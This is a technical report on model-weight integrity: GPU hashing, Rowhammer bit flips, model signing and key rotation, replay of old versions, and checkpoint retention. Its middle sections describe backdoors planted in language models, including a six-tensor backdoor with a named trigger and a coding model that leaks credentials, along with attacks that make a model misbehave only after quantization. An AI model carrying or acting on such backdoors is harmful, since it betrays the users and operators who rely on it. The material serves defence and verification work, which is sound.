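Tensor hashes don't reveal the weights, but anyone with a suspected stolen copy could use them to confirm that it is genuine. A developer of a closed model should therefore keep the hashes private.

### Hashing on GPUs

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents software that hashes a model after it reaches GPU memory, so that the check applies to the copy the GPU will use. The GPU divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Because a model's tensors are scattered across GPU memory, the paper compares three ways of reading them. Copying them all into one region before hashing takes as much extra memory as the model itself. Hashing tensor by tensor gives a separate hash for each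 layer but is usually the slowest. Hashing the scattered blocks in place was fastest in most tests and needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for the largest model.

The tests covered five models with 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters, in files of 270 megabytes to 8.6 gigabytes. The GPU was an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of memory. For the baseline, a 64-core AMD Threadripper processor hashed each model file as a single stream, the method used by Sigstore, a tool for signing software.

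| Method on the GPU | Speed compared with the CPU baseline |
|---|---|
| Merkle tree in place, with SHA-256, BLAKE2b or SHA-3 | 11 to 269 times |
| Merkle tree with SHA-256, all three ways of reading | 1.1 to 30 times |
| Lattice hash | 5 to 500 times |

The largest speedups partly reflect a weak baseline, a single stream that uses only one CPU core. A Merkle tree can also run on many CPU cores, and if the work divided evenly, 30 of the processor's 64 cores could match the best SHA-256 result. The researchers wrote their own CPU version of the lattice hash because Sigstore has none.

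A lattice hash adds up the hashes of all the blocks, including each block's position so that swapping two blocks changes the total. When one block changes, the software subtracts its old hash and adds the new one, without touching the others. The sum must be long to be secure. The version Facebook published in 2019 uses 2,048 bytes, while Sentry uses 64. An attacker could prepare many harmless-looking variants of every block and search for a combination with the right total. By a rough calculation from the best-known attack of this type, doing this against Sentry's sum for a model with a million blocks would take around 2^45 steps, which is within reach of rented GPUs. Sentry's Merkle tree is a better choice for detecting tampering.

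*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a similar framework from Intel Labs. It computes SHA-256 and SHA-384 hashes on Intel GPUs, processing models too large for GPU memory one piece at a time. When a new version changes only some layers, it can reuse the old hashes for the rest. The paper claims that the framework cuts verification of a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but its text gives no timings, test hardware or baseline.

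The paper's estimates are also inconsistent. It estimates that hashing 100 gigabytes with SHA-256 on a CPU takes "several minutes", and that hashing 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each takes 50 to 100 hours. The second estimate works out at 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second, and at that rate 100 gigabytes would take only 36 to 72 seconds. The second estimate is more plausible for a recent processor with built-in SHA-256 instructions.

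For the example model's 800 gigabytes of weights, the times would be roughly:

| Method | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One CPU core, slowest hash in the Sentry tests | 0.33 GB/s | 40 minutes |
| One CPU core, SHA-256 | 2 GB/s (assumed) | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| 64 CPU cores, SHA-256 on separate pieces | 128 GB/s | 6 seconds |
| Eight GPUs, SHA-3 in place | About 710 GB/s | 1 second |

The first row is based on the 26 seconds that Gan and Ghodsi report for hashing their 8.6-gigabyte model on the CPU. The last row assumes that this was the SHA-3 time, which their GPU method reduced by a factor of 269, and that hashing time scales linearly with model size and across eight GPUs. Reading the weights from storage at 100 gigabytes per second takes 8 seconds, and 64 CPU cores can keep up with that, so faster hashing would save little time. The better reason to hash on the GPU is that it checks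 the weights in GPU memory, where the model uses them.

### Swaps between the check and the use

If a program checks the hash of a weights file and then reopens the file to load the model, an attacker with write access can replace the file between the two reads. The program should instead read the file once and load the same bytes it hashed.

Spoczynski and Melara discuss this danger at length and propose checking on the GPU to remove it. But the sample loader printed in their paper reads the file, hashes it, and then loads the model from disk a second time. It also marks every file as verified unless the caller supplies keys for checking signatures. The code may be simplified for publication, but a developer who copied it would get little protection.

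The paper's sample code for saving checkpoints has a related problem. It writes the file, reads it back and hashes the result, so if the disk damaged the file during writing, the hash of the damaged version would become the reference. A training program should hash the weights in memory before writing them, then read the file back and compare the hashes to check the write.

Checking weights on the GPU still relies on the host computer to run the check and act on the result. Spoczynski and Melara list attested verification and tamper-proof verification as future features of their design. Both depend on Intel TDX Connect, which extends the processor's trusted execution environment to the GPU. Gan and Ghodsi consider only tampering that happens before the weights reach GPU memory.

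### Silent errors during training

A faulty chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. If that result goes into the weights, the training program saves the damaged checkpoint and hashes it correctly, and every later check of the file will pass.

Silent data corruption is a practical problem in large training runs. In its 2023 technical report on Gemini, Google said it expected such errors to affect training every week or two. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 attributes six of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days to silent data corruption. At these rates, a 90-day run of similar size would have about six to thirteen known cases, plus any that nobody noticed.

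Hashes can still help during training if several groups of machines hold what should be identical copies of the weights. The groups hash their copies after the same step and compare the hashes. With three or more groups, if one hash differs from the rest, that copy is probably faulty. But the groups normally average their updates before applying them, so an error that occurs before the averaging reaches every copy and the hashes still match.

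Checking the arithmetic can catch some of these errors. When a chip multiplies two matrices, A and B, the column sums of the result should equal the row of A's column sums multiplied by B. For A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct result has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with column sums of 62 and 72. The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and multiplying them by B also gives 62 and 72. If the chip returned 47 instead of 43, the first sum would be 66 instead of 62. Chips round numbers during training, so the check has to allow small differences and can miss small errors. Engineers also watch for sudden jumps in the training error and repeat suspicious steps on other machines.

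### Bit flips in GPU memory

Weights can also change after a server has loaded them correctly. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells, and accessing one row very frequently can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows enough to flip bits. Rowhammer attacks do this deliberately.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics card, an RTX A6000. They assumed that the attacker could run programs on the same GPU as the victim, that the two users' data shared memory banks, and that error correction was off. They produced eight bit flips across four banks. Two of these could hit the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, and a single flip there reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to under 0.5%. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

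The researchers tested five image models, not language models, and had up to 50 attempts at each, which took about 30 minutes. They used the FP16 number format, but the same bit is also the highest exponent bit in bfloat16. They found no bit flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. Giving each customer a whole GPU, or a partition with separate memory channels, also prevents the sharing that the attack needs.

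The file on disk stays intact, so rehashing it would show nothing wrong, but hashing the weights in GPU memory would reveal the change. At Sentry's estimated SHA-3 rate, a GPU could hash 100 gigabytes of the example model in a little over a second, so an hourly check would take about 0.03% of its time. The model could still give wrong answers for up to an hour before the next check.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) works continuously. It stores extra bits with each small block of data, and on these cards it can correct one flipped bit per block and detect two. NVIDIA urged customers to turn it on in July 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. It would have corrected all the flips in the GPUHammer tests.

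ECC is a less complete defence than it first seemed. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced far more flips on four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards, including some blocks with two or three flipped bits. Three flips can make ECC "correct" the data to a wrong value without warning. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which forced a card reset. The researchers also showed that an ordinary program could gain administrator control of the host computer.

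The researchers saw no bit flips on the newer cards they tested, or on any with HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs. But TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA* describes the attack as still feasible on the A100, which uses HBM. The researchers argue only that ECC on such GPUs would not stop triple flips if someone managed to cause them.

ECC is still worth using because it corrects most accidental flips and makes attacks harder. OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing, passed on updated guidance from NVIDIA in August 2026. TecnoAndroid reports that NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with isolation between users. Operators should also monitor the number of corrected errors, because a sudden rise can indicate an attack or a failing chip. Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. They suggest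 stronger error correction and better defences inside the memory chips, which manufacturers would both have to provide.

### What to do when hashes do not match

A hash mismatch may come from an attack, a failing disk or a forgotten format conversion. Engineers should keep the evidence intact until they know the cause.

1. Stop the load and keep the suspect file. Servers that are already running a verified copy can continue.
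2. Read and hash the file again on another machine. If the hash now matches, suspect the first machine's memory, network connection or software, and take that machine out of service.
3. Confirm that both hashes cover the same thing, with the same hash function, piece size and file format. Look for a recorded re-encryption or conversion that would explain the difference.
4. Use the manifest or tree to locate the change, then compare the affected part with a good copy. A single flipped bit suggests faulty hardware, and a damaged block of exactly 4,096 bytes suggests a storage fault. Orderly changes confined to one layer suggest that a person or program edited the weights, although a careful attacker could imitate an accident.
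5. Check who has written to the file, and to the reference hash, since the last successful check. If there is no innocent explanation, treat the mismatch as a security incident, replace any data key the intruder could have used, and check every other model that the same account could change.
6. Restore a copy that matches the trusted reference, and check it again after loading. Nobody should clear the alarm by replacing the reference with the new file's hash.

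In a training run, checkpoints saved after the fault may contain its effects and still match their hashes, so the team has to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault. If the example developer kept only the ten latest checkpoints, those would cover just five hours, and an error that took a day to notice would be in all of them.

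## Signing models and checking signatures before loading

An intruder who can replace a model's files can often replace the reference hashes stored beside them, so developers sign the list of hashes. They can then distribute the signed list and the files through servers they do not control.

A small example shows how an RSA signature works. Suppose the list has the hash 5. The signer raises 5 to a secret power, 7, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 14 to the public power, 3, and dividing by 33, which leaves 5 again. If an intruder changes the list so that its hash is 6, the check still gives 5, which no longer matches. Working out the secret power requires factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor in practice. Model signing mostly uses elliptic curves, which rely on different arithmetic.

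### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of free software, published a common format for signed models in June 2025. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, it works for models of any size and file type. Signing and checking take six steps:

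1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder. It can hash very large files in parts.
2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash.
3. It signs the whole manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file, called a detached signature, and leaves the model's own files unchanged.
5. The recipient's program checks that the signature fits the manifest and comes from the expected signer.
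6. It hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest.

In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends one signed manifest for the whole collection of files, for two reasons. If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old configuration file, and both signatures would be valid. Users would also have to fetch and check many signatures.

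A manifest for a small model might list three files (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| File | Contents | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | Weights | 4be1…c09f |
| config.json | Architecture settings | a730…215c |
| tokenizer.json | Rules for splitting text into tokens | 18df…77e2 |

The recipient's program must refuse to load the model in each of these cases:

| What arrives | What the check finds |
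|---|---|
| An altered config.json | Its hash differs from a730…215c |
| No tokenizer.json | The manifest lists a file that the folder lacks |
| An additional file, load_model.py | The folder has a file that the manifest lacks |
| Altered files with an altered manifest | The signature does not fit the manifest |
| Altered files with a manifest that somebody else signed | The signature is valid but the signer is wrong |

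A signature from the wrong signer is the easiest problem to miss, because the signature is still valid. The attackers who copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter in 2026 could have signed their version with their own key. Only users who required OpenAI's signature would have noticed, and they would have needed to get OpenAI's signing identity from somewhere other than the fake download page.

A signing program can also skip files. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the software that implements the format, says that the software ignores Git's version-control files by default. The signature does not protect skipped files, so nothing should read them while loading the model. The Coalition for Secure AI also lets recipients check only the files they use, which saves time when a folder holds the same weights in several formats, but the loader then has to be unable to open the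 rest.

The coalition advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication, and to sign it again when they publish it. Recipients should check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) adds a check whenever someone uses a model as the starting point for another.

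### Key pairs, certificates and Sigstore

The format leaves the choice of signing key open, and developers have three main options:

| | Long-lived key pair | Certificate authority | Sigstore's public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What recipients need to know | The public key | The authority's certificate and the signer's name | The signer's account and login provider |
| What a forger needs | The private key | A signer's private key, or control of the authority | Control of the account |
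| Where a forgery leaves a trace | Nowhere, unless someone finds the forged model | In the authority's records, if the forger had it issue a certificate | In a public log |

A long-lived key pair is the simplest option and works without an internet connection. The developer can keep the private key in an HSM, which the model-signing software supports. But every recipient has to get the right public key, and get a new one whenever the developer replaces it. A certificate authority reduces this work by signing certificates that link public keys to names. Recipients who trust the authority can then accept a new key without being told about it separately.

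Sigstore lets developers sign models without storing a private key. The developer, or an automated training program, logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links a newly made key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. On the public service it lasts ten minutes, and one processor core needs nearly seven minutes to hash the example model's 800 gigabytes, so the signing program should finish hashing before it requests the certificate. The program then signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in a public log that nobody can alter undetected, and discards the private key. Recipients can check the signature years later because the log entry shows that the signer made it while the certificate was valid.

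The log is meant to expose an insider or intruder who signs a model in the company's name, but it works only if the company monitors the log for its own identity and investigates unexpected entries. Sigstore also makes the login as valuable as a private key used to be, and the attackers of October 2026 stole credentials.

For an openly published model, the log reveals little private information and lets outsiders check every release. It reveals more about an unreleased model, because each entry names the account or automated process that signed and gives the time. If the example developer signed every checkpoint this way, its 4,320 entries, which nobody could delete afterwards, would show competitors when the run started, how often it saved, when it broke down and when it ended.

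Developers of closed models can run a private Sigstore service with its own log, or sign with a key held in an HSM. Outsiders can't monitor a private log, so a team that has no part in releasing models should monitor it.

### Replacing and revoking signing keys

Signing keys are easier to retire than encryption keys. A developer must keep an old decryption key, and keep it secret, for as long as it needs the files that key decrypts. But it can destroy a private signing key as soon as it starts using a new one, because recipients check old signatures with the public key.

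*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes three levels of keys. A root key stays in an HSM for years and signs the keys used for models. Each model family has its own key, which lasts months. Below these are keys that last days or weeks and sign the outputs of a running model. Recipients need to trust only the root key in advance, so the developer can replace the other keys without contacting every recipient. The proposal is a single author's draft, which expired in October 2026 and has no official standing.

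Its detailed rotation rules cover only the output keys. The developer replaces them at least monthly, publishes each new key before using it, and keeps the old one on the public list for 30 days. Thirty days would be too short for model keys, since servers may still be loading a model two years after its release. A retired model key should stay on the list, marked with its first and last dates of use.

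Someone who steals a signing key can sign a harmful model and put any date on it. A trusted timestamp prevents this backdating. An independent service signs the hash of the signature together with the current time, which proves that the signature existed by then. Suppose a developer signs and timestamps a release on March 3, and a thief takes the key on June 10. Recipients can keep accepting the March release and reject any signature from that key that lacks a timestamp from before June 10. Without timestamps, they would have to reject everything the key ever signed.

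It is often uncertain when a signing key was stolen, so the developer should take the earliest date that investigators cannot rule out and re-sign every model it released after that. Before re-signing, it must compare each model with hashes stored elsewhere, or it might sign the intruder's version. Hashing and signing take seconds or minutes, but informing recipients takes longer, and a server with no internet connection will accept the stolen key until somebody updates its key list.

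Sigstore's short-lived keys rarely need revoking, but an intruder who briefly controls a signer's account can create signatures that still pass verification afterwards. Recipients then need a list of the specific signatures to reject.

Sharif also notes that a quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures in his design. Replacing them is less urgent than replacing the public-key methods that protect data keys, because an attacker gains nothing by recording signatures now. A forger would need the quantum computer while recipients still accepted the old key. Root keys meant to last for many years deserve attention first.

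### Replay of an older version

A model's signature remains valid after the developer replaces the model. Suppose version 3 of the example model answers certain dangerous requests, and version 4 fixes this. An intruder who can write to the model store puts back version 3 along with its original manifest and signature. Every hash matches and the signature comes from the expected signer, so the server loads the faulty model.

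The simplest defence is to configure each server with the hash of the one manifest it may load. Someone must then update that hash at every release, and an intruder must not be able to change it.

When there are many servers, the developer can publish a signed release record with a serial number, the hash of the current manifest and an expiry date. Suppose record 12 points to version 4 and expires after seven days. A server that has received record 12 rejects record 11. If an intruder blocks new records to keep the server on an old version, the server raises an alarm within seven days. To return to version 3, the developer issues record 13, which points to it. The Update Framework, an established design for distributing software updates, also combines rising numbers with expiry dates. A newly installed server has no earlier record, so it depends on the expiry date alone. The OpenSSF format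 has a section for extra fields that could hold a version number, but Maruseac and colleagues list support for it as future work.

Pinning the exact hash also protects users against a signer who turns hostile. In the malware case of November 2026, the later version with the harmful chat template would have passed a check for the uploader's signature, but a server that accepted only the first version's hash would have refused it.

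### Fine-tuned, quantized and merged models

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, and merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. Both change the weights, as quantization does, so the original signatures don't match the new weights. Whoever makes the new model has to sign it and should add a provenance statement, which is a signed claim about what process and inputs produced the model.

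Suppose the example developer fine-tunes its model for conversation and others then adapt it:

| New model | Who signs | What the statement should record |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, 800 GB | The developer | Hashes of the original model and the fine-tuning data, and the training program and settings |
| 4-bit copy, 200 GB | Whoever converts it | Hash of the chat model, and the conversion program and settings |
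| Merged model, 800 GB | Whoever merges it | Hashes of every parent model, and the proportions used |

A recipient of the 4-bit copy checks its signature and then follows the statements back to the signed original. If the original later turns out to have a flaw, operators can search the statements for every model derived from it.

These statements can be false. The Coalition for Secure AI leaves recipients to decide which signers to trust, and to stop trusting any who have made a false claim. Quantization allows a stronger check if the conversion is repeatable, because anyone with the chat model can run it again and compare hashes.

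Sharif suggests instead that the converter publish the rounding error for each layer, so that recipients can reject a copy with unusually large errors. This would catch crude tampering, but it can miss an attack that Sharif lists among the main threats, in which a model behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized. Suppose the conversion rounds weights to the nearest 0.01. A weight of 0.0349 becomes 0.03 and one of 0.0351 becomes 0.04, with a rounding error of 0.0049 in both cases. An attacker who prepares the full-precision model can nudge many weights across such boundaries, which barely changes that model but noticeably changes the quantized one. Because the conversion is done correctly, the rounding errors are normal and repeating it gives the same hash. Users should therefore test the quantized copy rather than rely on tests of the original.

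Software for provenance is less developed than software for signing. The model-signing package records only paths and hashes, and a separate project generates provenance statements for models built on GitHub or Google Cloud.

### Files that run code when loaded

Many developers have distributed models in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can call almost any function on the computer, so loading a malicious file can install malware before the model produces any output. Google (2025) lists both this and altering the weights as ways to attack a model's supply chain.

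A signature on a pickle file shows who approved the code inside it. The code can still be harmful if the signer was careless, or if an intruder added it before the file was signed. The recipient must check the signature before any program loads the file, because loading runs the code.

Safer formats contain no instructions for a loader to execute. A safetensors file contains a short description of each tensor (its name, number format, shape and position), followed by the numbers themselves. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a ban on pickle as an example of a rule that recipients can enforce as well as checking signatures. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used training library, restrict by default what a pickle file may call, but in 2025 researchers found a way around the same restriction in earlier versions.

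A model folder can still be unsafe after the weights are converted to another format, because it may also contain a loading script, as the fake Privacy Filter did, or a chat template that makes an application run hidden code. The manifest should cover these files, and the loader should not run scripts that arrive with a model. Old checkpoints also need care, because training programs have often saved optimizer states in pickle. Staff should convert them on an isolated machine, since reading a pickle file can run code inside it.

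### A backdoor in six tensors

*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a signed manifest against a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. The target was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters that looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table of learned values and mixes the results into its calculations. The researchers changed only the six tensors that control the mixing, not the table. These tensors hold 0.019% of the parameters. The altered model gave harmful answers to 64% of 50 test requests when the prompt contained the trigger "ZQV-7192", and to none without it. It answered 84 of 100 ordinary questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could easily be chance.

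The verification program checks the signed manifest, hashes every file again and blocks the model from loading if any file is missing, extra or altered. It accepted the original model and rejected the altered version, identifying exactly the six changed tensors. Whole-file hashes could have shown only which files had changed, so the program must have compared individual tensors too.

This result was expected, since any change to a file changes its hash. The test also provides evidence about how much a manifest has to cover, because checking only the table, or only everything outside the model's memory system, would have found no problem. In designs that distribute the table separately, the manifest must also tie it to the exact version of the model it belongs to.

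Fogel and colleagues name the cases their program cannot catch: a model that was already malicious when its developer signed it, an intruder who controls the signing or build system, and changes made after the check. Developers can make misuse of the signing system harder by keeping the key in an HSM and requiring two people to approve each release. Hashing the weights again in GPU memory catches some later changes. None of these measures helps when the developer unknowingly signs a backdoored model.

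The researchers planted their backdoor in a copy of the model converted to GGUF, a format many people use to run models on their own computers. A developer's signature on its original files does not cover converted copies. A user who downloads one from someone else has to trust that person's signature, if there is one.

### Provenance before behavior

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA in October 2026 for companies that run open models themselves. The guidance advises them to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using signatures to confirm that they have the file the developer published before testing what the model does. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes the reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an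 artifact is, only how it behaves."

The trigger in BadEngram consisted of three capital letters, a hyphen and four digits. Even a tester who knew this format would have about 176 million possibilities to try, and a real tester would not know it. The same article reports a similar experiment by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in a smaller Qwen model. When the model ran inside a coding tool and the trigger appeared, it disclosed the project's credentials.

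Establishing provenance first is also practical because test results apply only to the exact files tested. A company that cannot identify its files cannot use anyone else's results or be sure that its own still apply. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes that testers sign their results together with the model's hash.

Knowing who published a model does not establish whether that developer deserves trust. Help Net Security cites researchers at F5 Labs, who point out that most developers of open models do not disclose their training data and that nobody guarantees the integrity of their training. A signature from such a developer only rules out tampering by others. Tools that look for backdoors directly would help, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes properties of backdoors that could form the basis of a practical scanner.

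The coalition claims too much when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because a signature also proves who released a faulty model.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record integrity as an open risk for models without a signature, but do not tell them to reject such models outright. A company can reduce the risk by downloading from the developer's official account, comparing the hashes with those of a copy obtained by another route, and signing its own manifest of the version it tested. That signature will expose later changes, but it cannot show that the original download was genuine.

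### Who signs and checks models

There is little public evidence of adoption, and much of it comes from companies that helped create the format. NVIDIA calls itself the first major model hub to offer cryptographic signing, which it does in its NGC catalogue. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the OpenSSF project, says NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes there itself, which would leave out other companies' models. HiddenLayer also reported that Google was working on a prototype. The Sigstore package's listing still classed the software as an early "alpha" version in October 2025, six months after OpenSSF announced its first stable release.

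Sigstore's developers hoped that model libraries such as Hugging Face and Kaggle would check signatures at upload and show the result on each model's page. Fogel and colleagues describe Hugging Face's security in 2026 as focused on malware and unsafe loading. Microsoft and NVIDIA needed a rule for unsigned models, which also suggests that companies still encounter them often.

The two companies next worked on model behavior. In December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and training methods developed with Microsoft and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. NVIDIA may soon have more influence over signing too, because it has agreed to buy Hugging Face. If it extended its signing practice from NGC to Hugging Face, signatures would reach far more users, though uploaders would have to sign most of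 the models themselves.

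## How often to save checkpoints, and which to keep or delete

After a failure, a run must repeat all the work it did since its last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces that repeated work, but each save pauses training. The example run's 30-minute interval balances the time lost to repeated work against the time lost to pauses.

### Deriving the save interval

Engineers usually find this balance with a rule that John Young published in 1974 and John Daly later refined. Let C be the pause for each save, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between saves. Pauses take up a share C/T of the run. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, which *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows to be true for any pattern of failures, so each one costs T/2 of repeated work:

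share of time lost = C/T + T/(2M)

Multiplied together, the two terms always give C/(2M), whatever the interval. Their sum is therefore smallest when they are equal, and setting C/T = T/(2M) gives

T = √(2CM)

Writing the example's 5.6-terabyte checkpoint at 100 gigabytes per second takes 56 seconds, so training pauses for about a minute if it waits for the write. With a failure every 7.5 hours, or 450 minutes, T = √(2 × 1 × 450) = 30 minutes.

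| Interval | Lost to pauses | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10.0% | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| 15 minutes | 6.7% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 30 minutes | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 60 minutes | 1.7% | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| 120 minutes | 0.8% | 13.3% | 14.2% |

Even with the best interval, we lose six days out of 90. The 4,320 one-minute pauses to save checkpoints take up three days, and 288 failures that each destroy 15 minutes of work take up the other three. Halving or doubling the interval adds only a day and a half to the total, so a rough estimate of the failure rate is good enough.

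If each restart takes 15 minutes, the 288 failures add another three days, but restart time hardly changes the best interval. The refined formula in *Checkpointing to minimize completion time for Inter-dependent Parallel Processes on Volunteer Grids* (2016) subtracts one save time and gives 29.5 minutes. The version in *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) adds one save time and gives 31.5 minutes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) maximises the share of time the system is available and also arrives at 31.5 minutes.

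### Failure rates in large runs

If machines fail independently, doubling their number halves the average time between failures. *MoFa* (2025) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, where 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or one about every three hours. At that rate per GPU, a cluster of about 6,800 GPUs would average 7.5 hours between failures, as in the example. *FFTrainer* (2025) also estimates a breakdown every three hours for tens of thousands of GPUs, counting only GPU faults.

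The largest clusters fail more often. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for 100,000 GPUs in which each network link fails only once in five years on average. The first failure would still come after about 26 minutes (43,800 hours divided by 100,000 links).

At the other end of the scale, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a run on 504 GPUs with 56.2 hours between failures. Twenty-three training jobs that ended abnormally lost an average of 0.98 hours each, close to half the 2.2 hours between saves in one stage of the run. That interval was about three times the optimum, which implies that each save took about 17 seconds. By the formula, saving at the optimal interval would have recovered slightly less than 1% of the run's time.

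| Cluster | Time between failures | Best interval with a 60-second pause | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 504 GPUs, *From Detection to Recovery* | 56.2 hours | 82 minutes | 2.4% |
| Example run | 7.5 hours | 30 minutes | 6.7% |
| 16,384 GPUs, Llama 3 | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 100,000 GPUs, network links only | 26 minutes | 7 minutes | 28% |

No checkpoint interval works in the last case. A developer at that scale has to shorten the pause, keep training through some failures without restarting, or both.

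Better checkpointing can't recover all the time lost to failures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a survey that found Meta spent 56% of the training time of its earlier OPT-175B model dealing with failures. Engineers still have to notice a fault, replace the machine and reconnect the others. *FFTrainer* cites a case in which just reconnecting 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds.

The rule also assumes that every failure sends the whole run back to its last checkpoint, as *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) points out. Some newer methods avoid that full rollback. Guo and Tomlinson describe dynamic replay, in which the surviving machines recompute only the part of a training step that a failed machine was working on. If replay handled three of every four failures in the example run, the run would need a full reload only every 30 hours, and the best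 interval would double to an hour.

### Background and partial saves

With background (asynchronous) saving, C in the formula is the training time lost to each save, which is less than the time the save takes to finish. Suppose copying the checkpoint to ordinary memory pauses training for 5 seconds, and the upload then slows training by 10% for a minute. Each save loses 5 + 6 = 11 seconds of training, so the best interval falls to about 13 minutes and the total time lost drops from 6.7% to 2.9%.

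Ignoring the slowdown from saving would give an interval of under 9 minutes, but *FFTrainer* warns that frequent saves significantly reduce efficiency even when they run in the background. A failure during an upload also sends the run back to the previous complete checkpoint.

Incremental saves write only part of the state. Ordinary training changes nearly every weight at every step, so saving only the changes helps less than it does for documents or databases. One alternative is to save some layers more often than others. *LayerCheck* (2026) does this for post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions. In simulations with failures 0.01 to 3 hours apart, it left a larger share of time for useful training than the methods it was compared with. The timings came from a 7-billion-parameter model, so they are weak evidence for a 400-billion-parameter model.

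Partial saves complicate deletion. If a restart needs Monday's full save and Tuesday's changes, a cleanup program that deletes Monday's file makes Tuesday's unusable too. The program has to keep or delete such files together.

*All is Not Lost* (2025) describes a way to recover from a crash without checkpoints, by rebuilding a lost group of layers from the neighbouring groups. The paper tested it only on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Even if the method works for much larger models, it replaces checkpoints only for crash recovery. If a run has learned from bad data without anyone noticing, its operators still need an older checkpoint to return to.

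### A retention schedule

Keeping the latest six checkpoints and one from each of the 90 days takes (6 + 90) × 5.6 terabytes, or about 0.54 petabytes. That is about 2% of the 24.2 petabytes needed to keep all 4,320. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, the monthly storage cost falls from about $484,000 to about $11,000.

The developer also needs rules for checkpoints that matter for longer. Milestones are saves from chosen points in the run, such as just before a change of training data. Copies under legal hold are evidence that the company has to preserve for a lawsuit or investigation. A possible schedule is:

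| Class | What the developer keeps | Size | Owner | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | Latest six saves | 34 TB | Training lead | About three hours |
| Daily | One a day | 504 TB | Training lead | 90 days after the run ends |
| Milestone | Ten of the daily saves | 56 TB | Research lead | Review after two years |
| Released | Original, chat and 4-bit weights | 1.8 TB | Release manager | Review when the model leaves service |
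| Legal hold | Checkpoints that the lawyers name | Varies | Legal department | When the lawyers lift the hold, with a review every six months |

Once the daily saves expire, about 58 terabytes remain. A second copy at another site would double each figure. The owner should be a named person with a deputy, because files whose owner has left the company tend to stay forever.

The cleanup program can destroy a run, so it should delete an old checkpoint only after a newer one has its completion record and has passed its hash check. Keeping checkpoints based only on how many have been saved since is also risky, because a faulty program that saves every minute would replace all six recent checkpoints in six minutes. Requiring a minimum age before deletion prevents this.

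When a legal hold covers specific checkpoints, the team should copy them to separate storage and leave the normal schedule running. If the team stopped all deletion instead, the example run would accumulate 269 terabytes a day.

### How late discovery sets the minimum

A crash is obvious at once, so the developer can resume training from the latest checkpoint. Corrupted weights and poisoned training data (data that someone has altered to plant a flaw) may go unnoticed for weeks, so the developer also needs a checkpoint older than the longest time it expects such a problem to go unnoticed.

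Suppose a faulty chip damages the example model at midday on day 44 and the team notices at midday on day 56. What it loses depends on what it kept:

| Checkpoints kept | Newest undamaged one | Training to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Latest six | None | 55.5 days |
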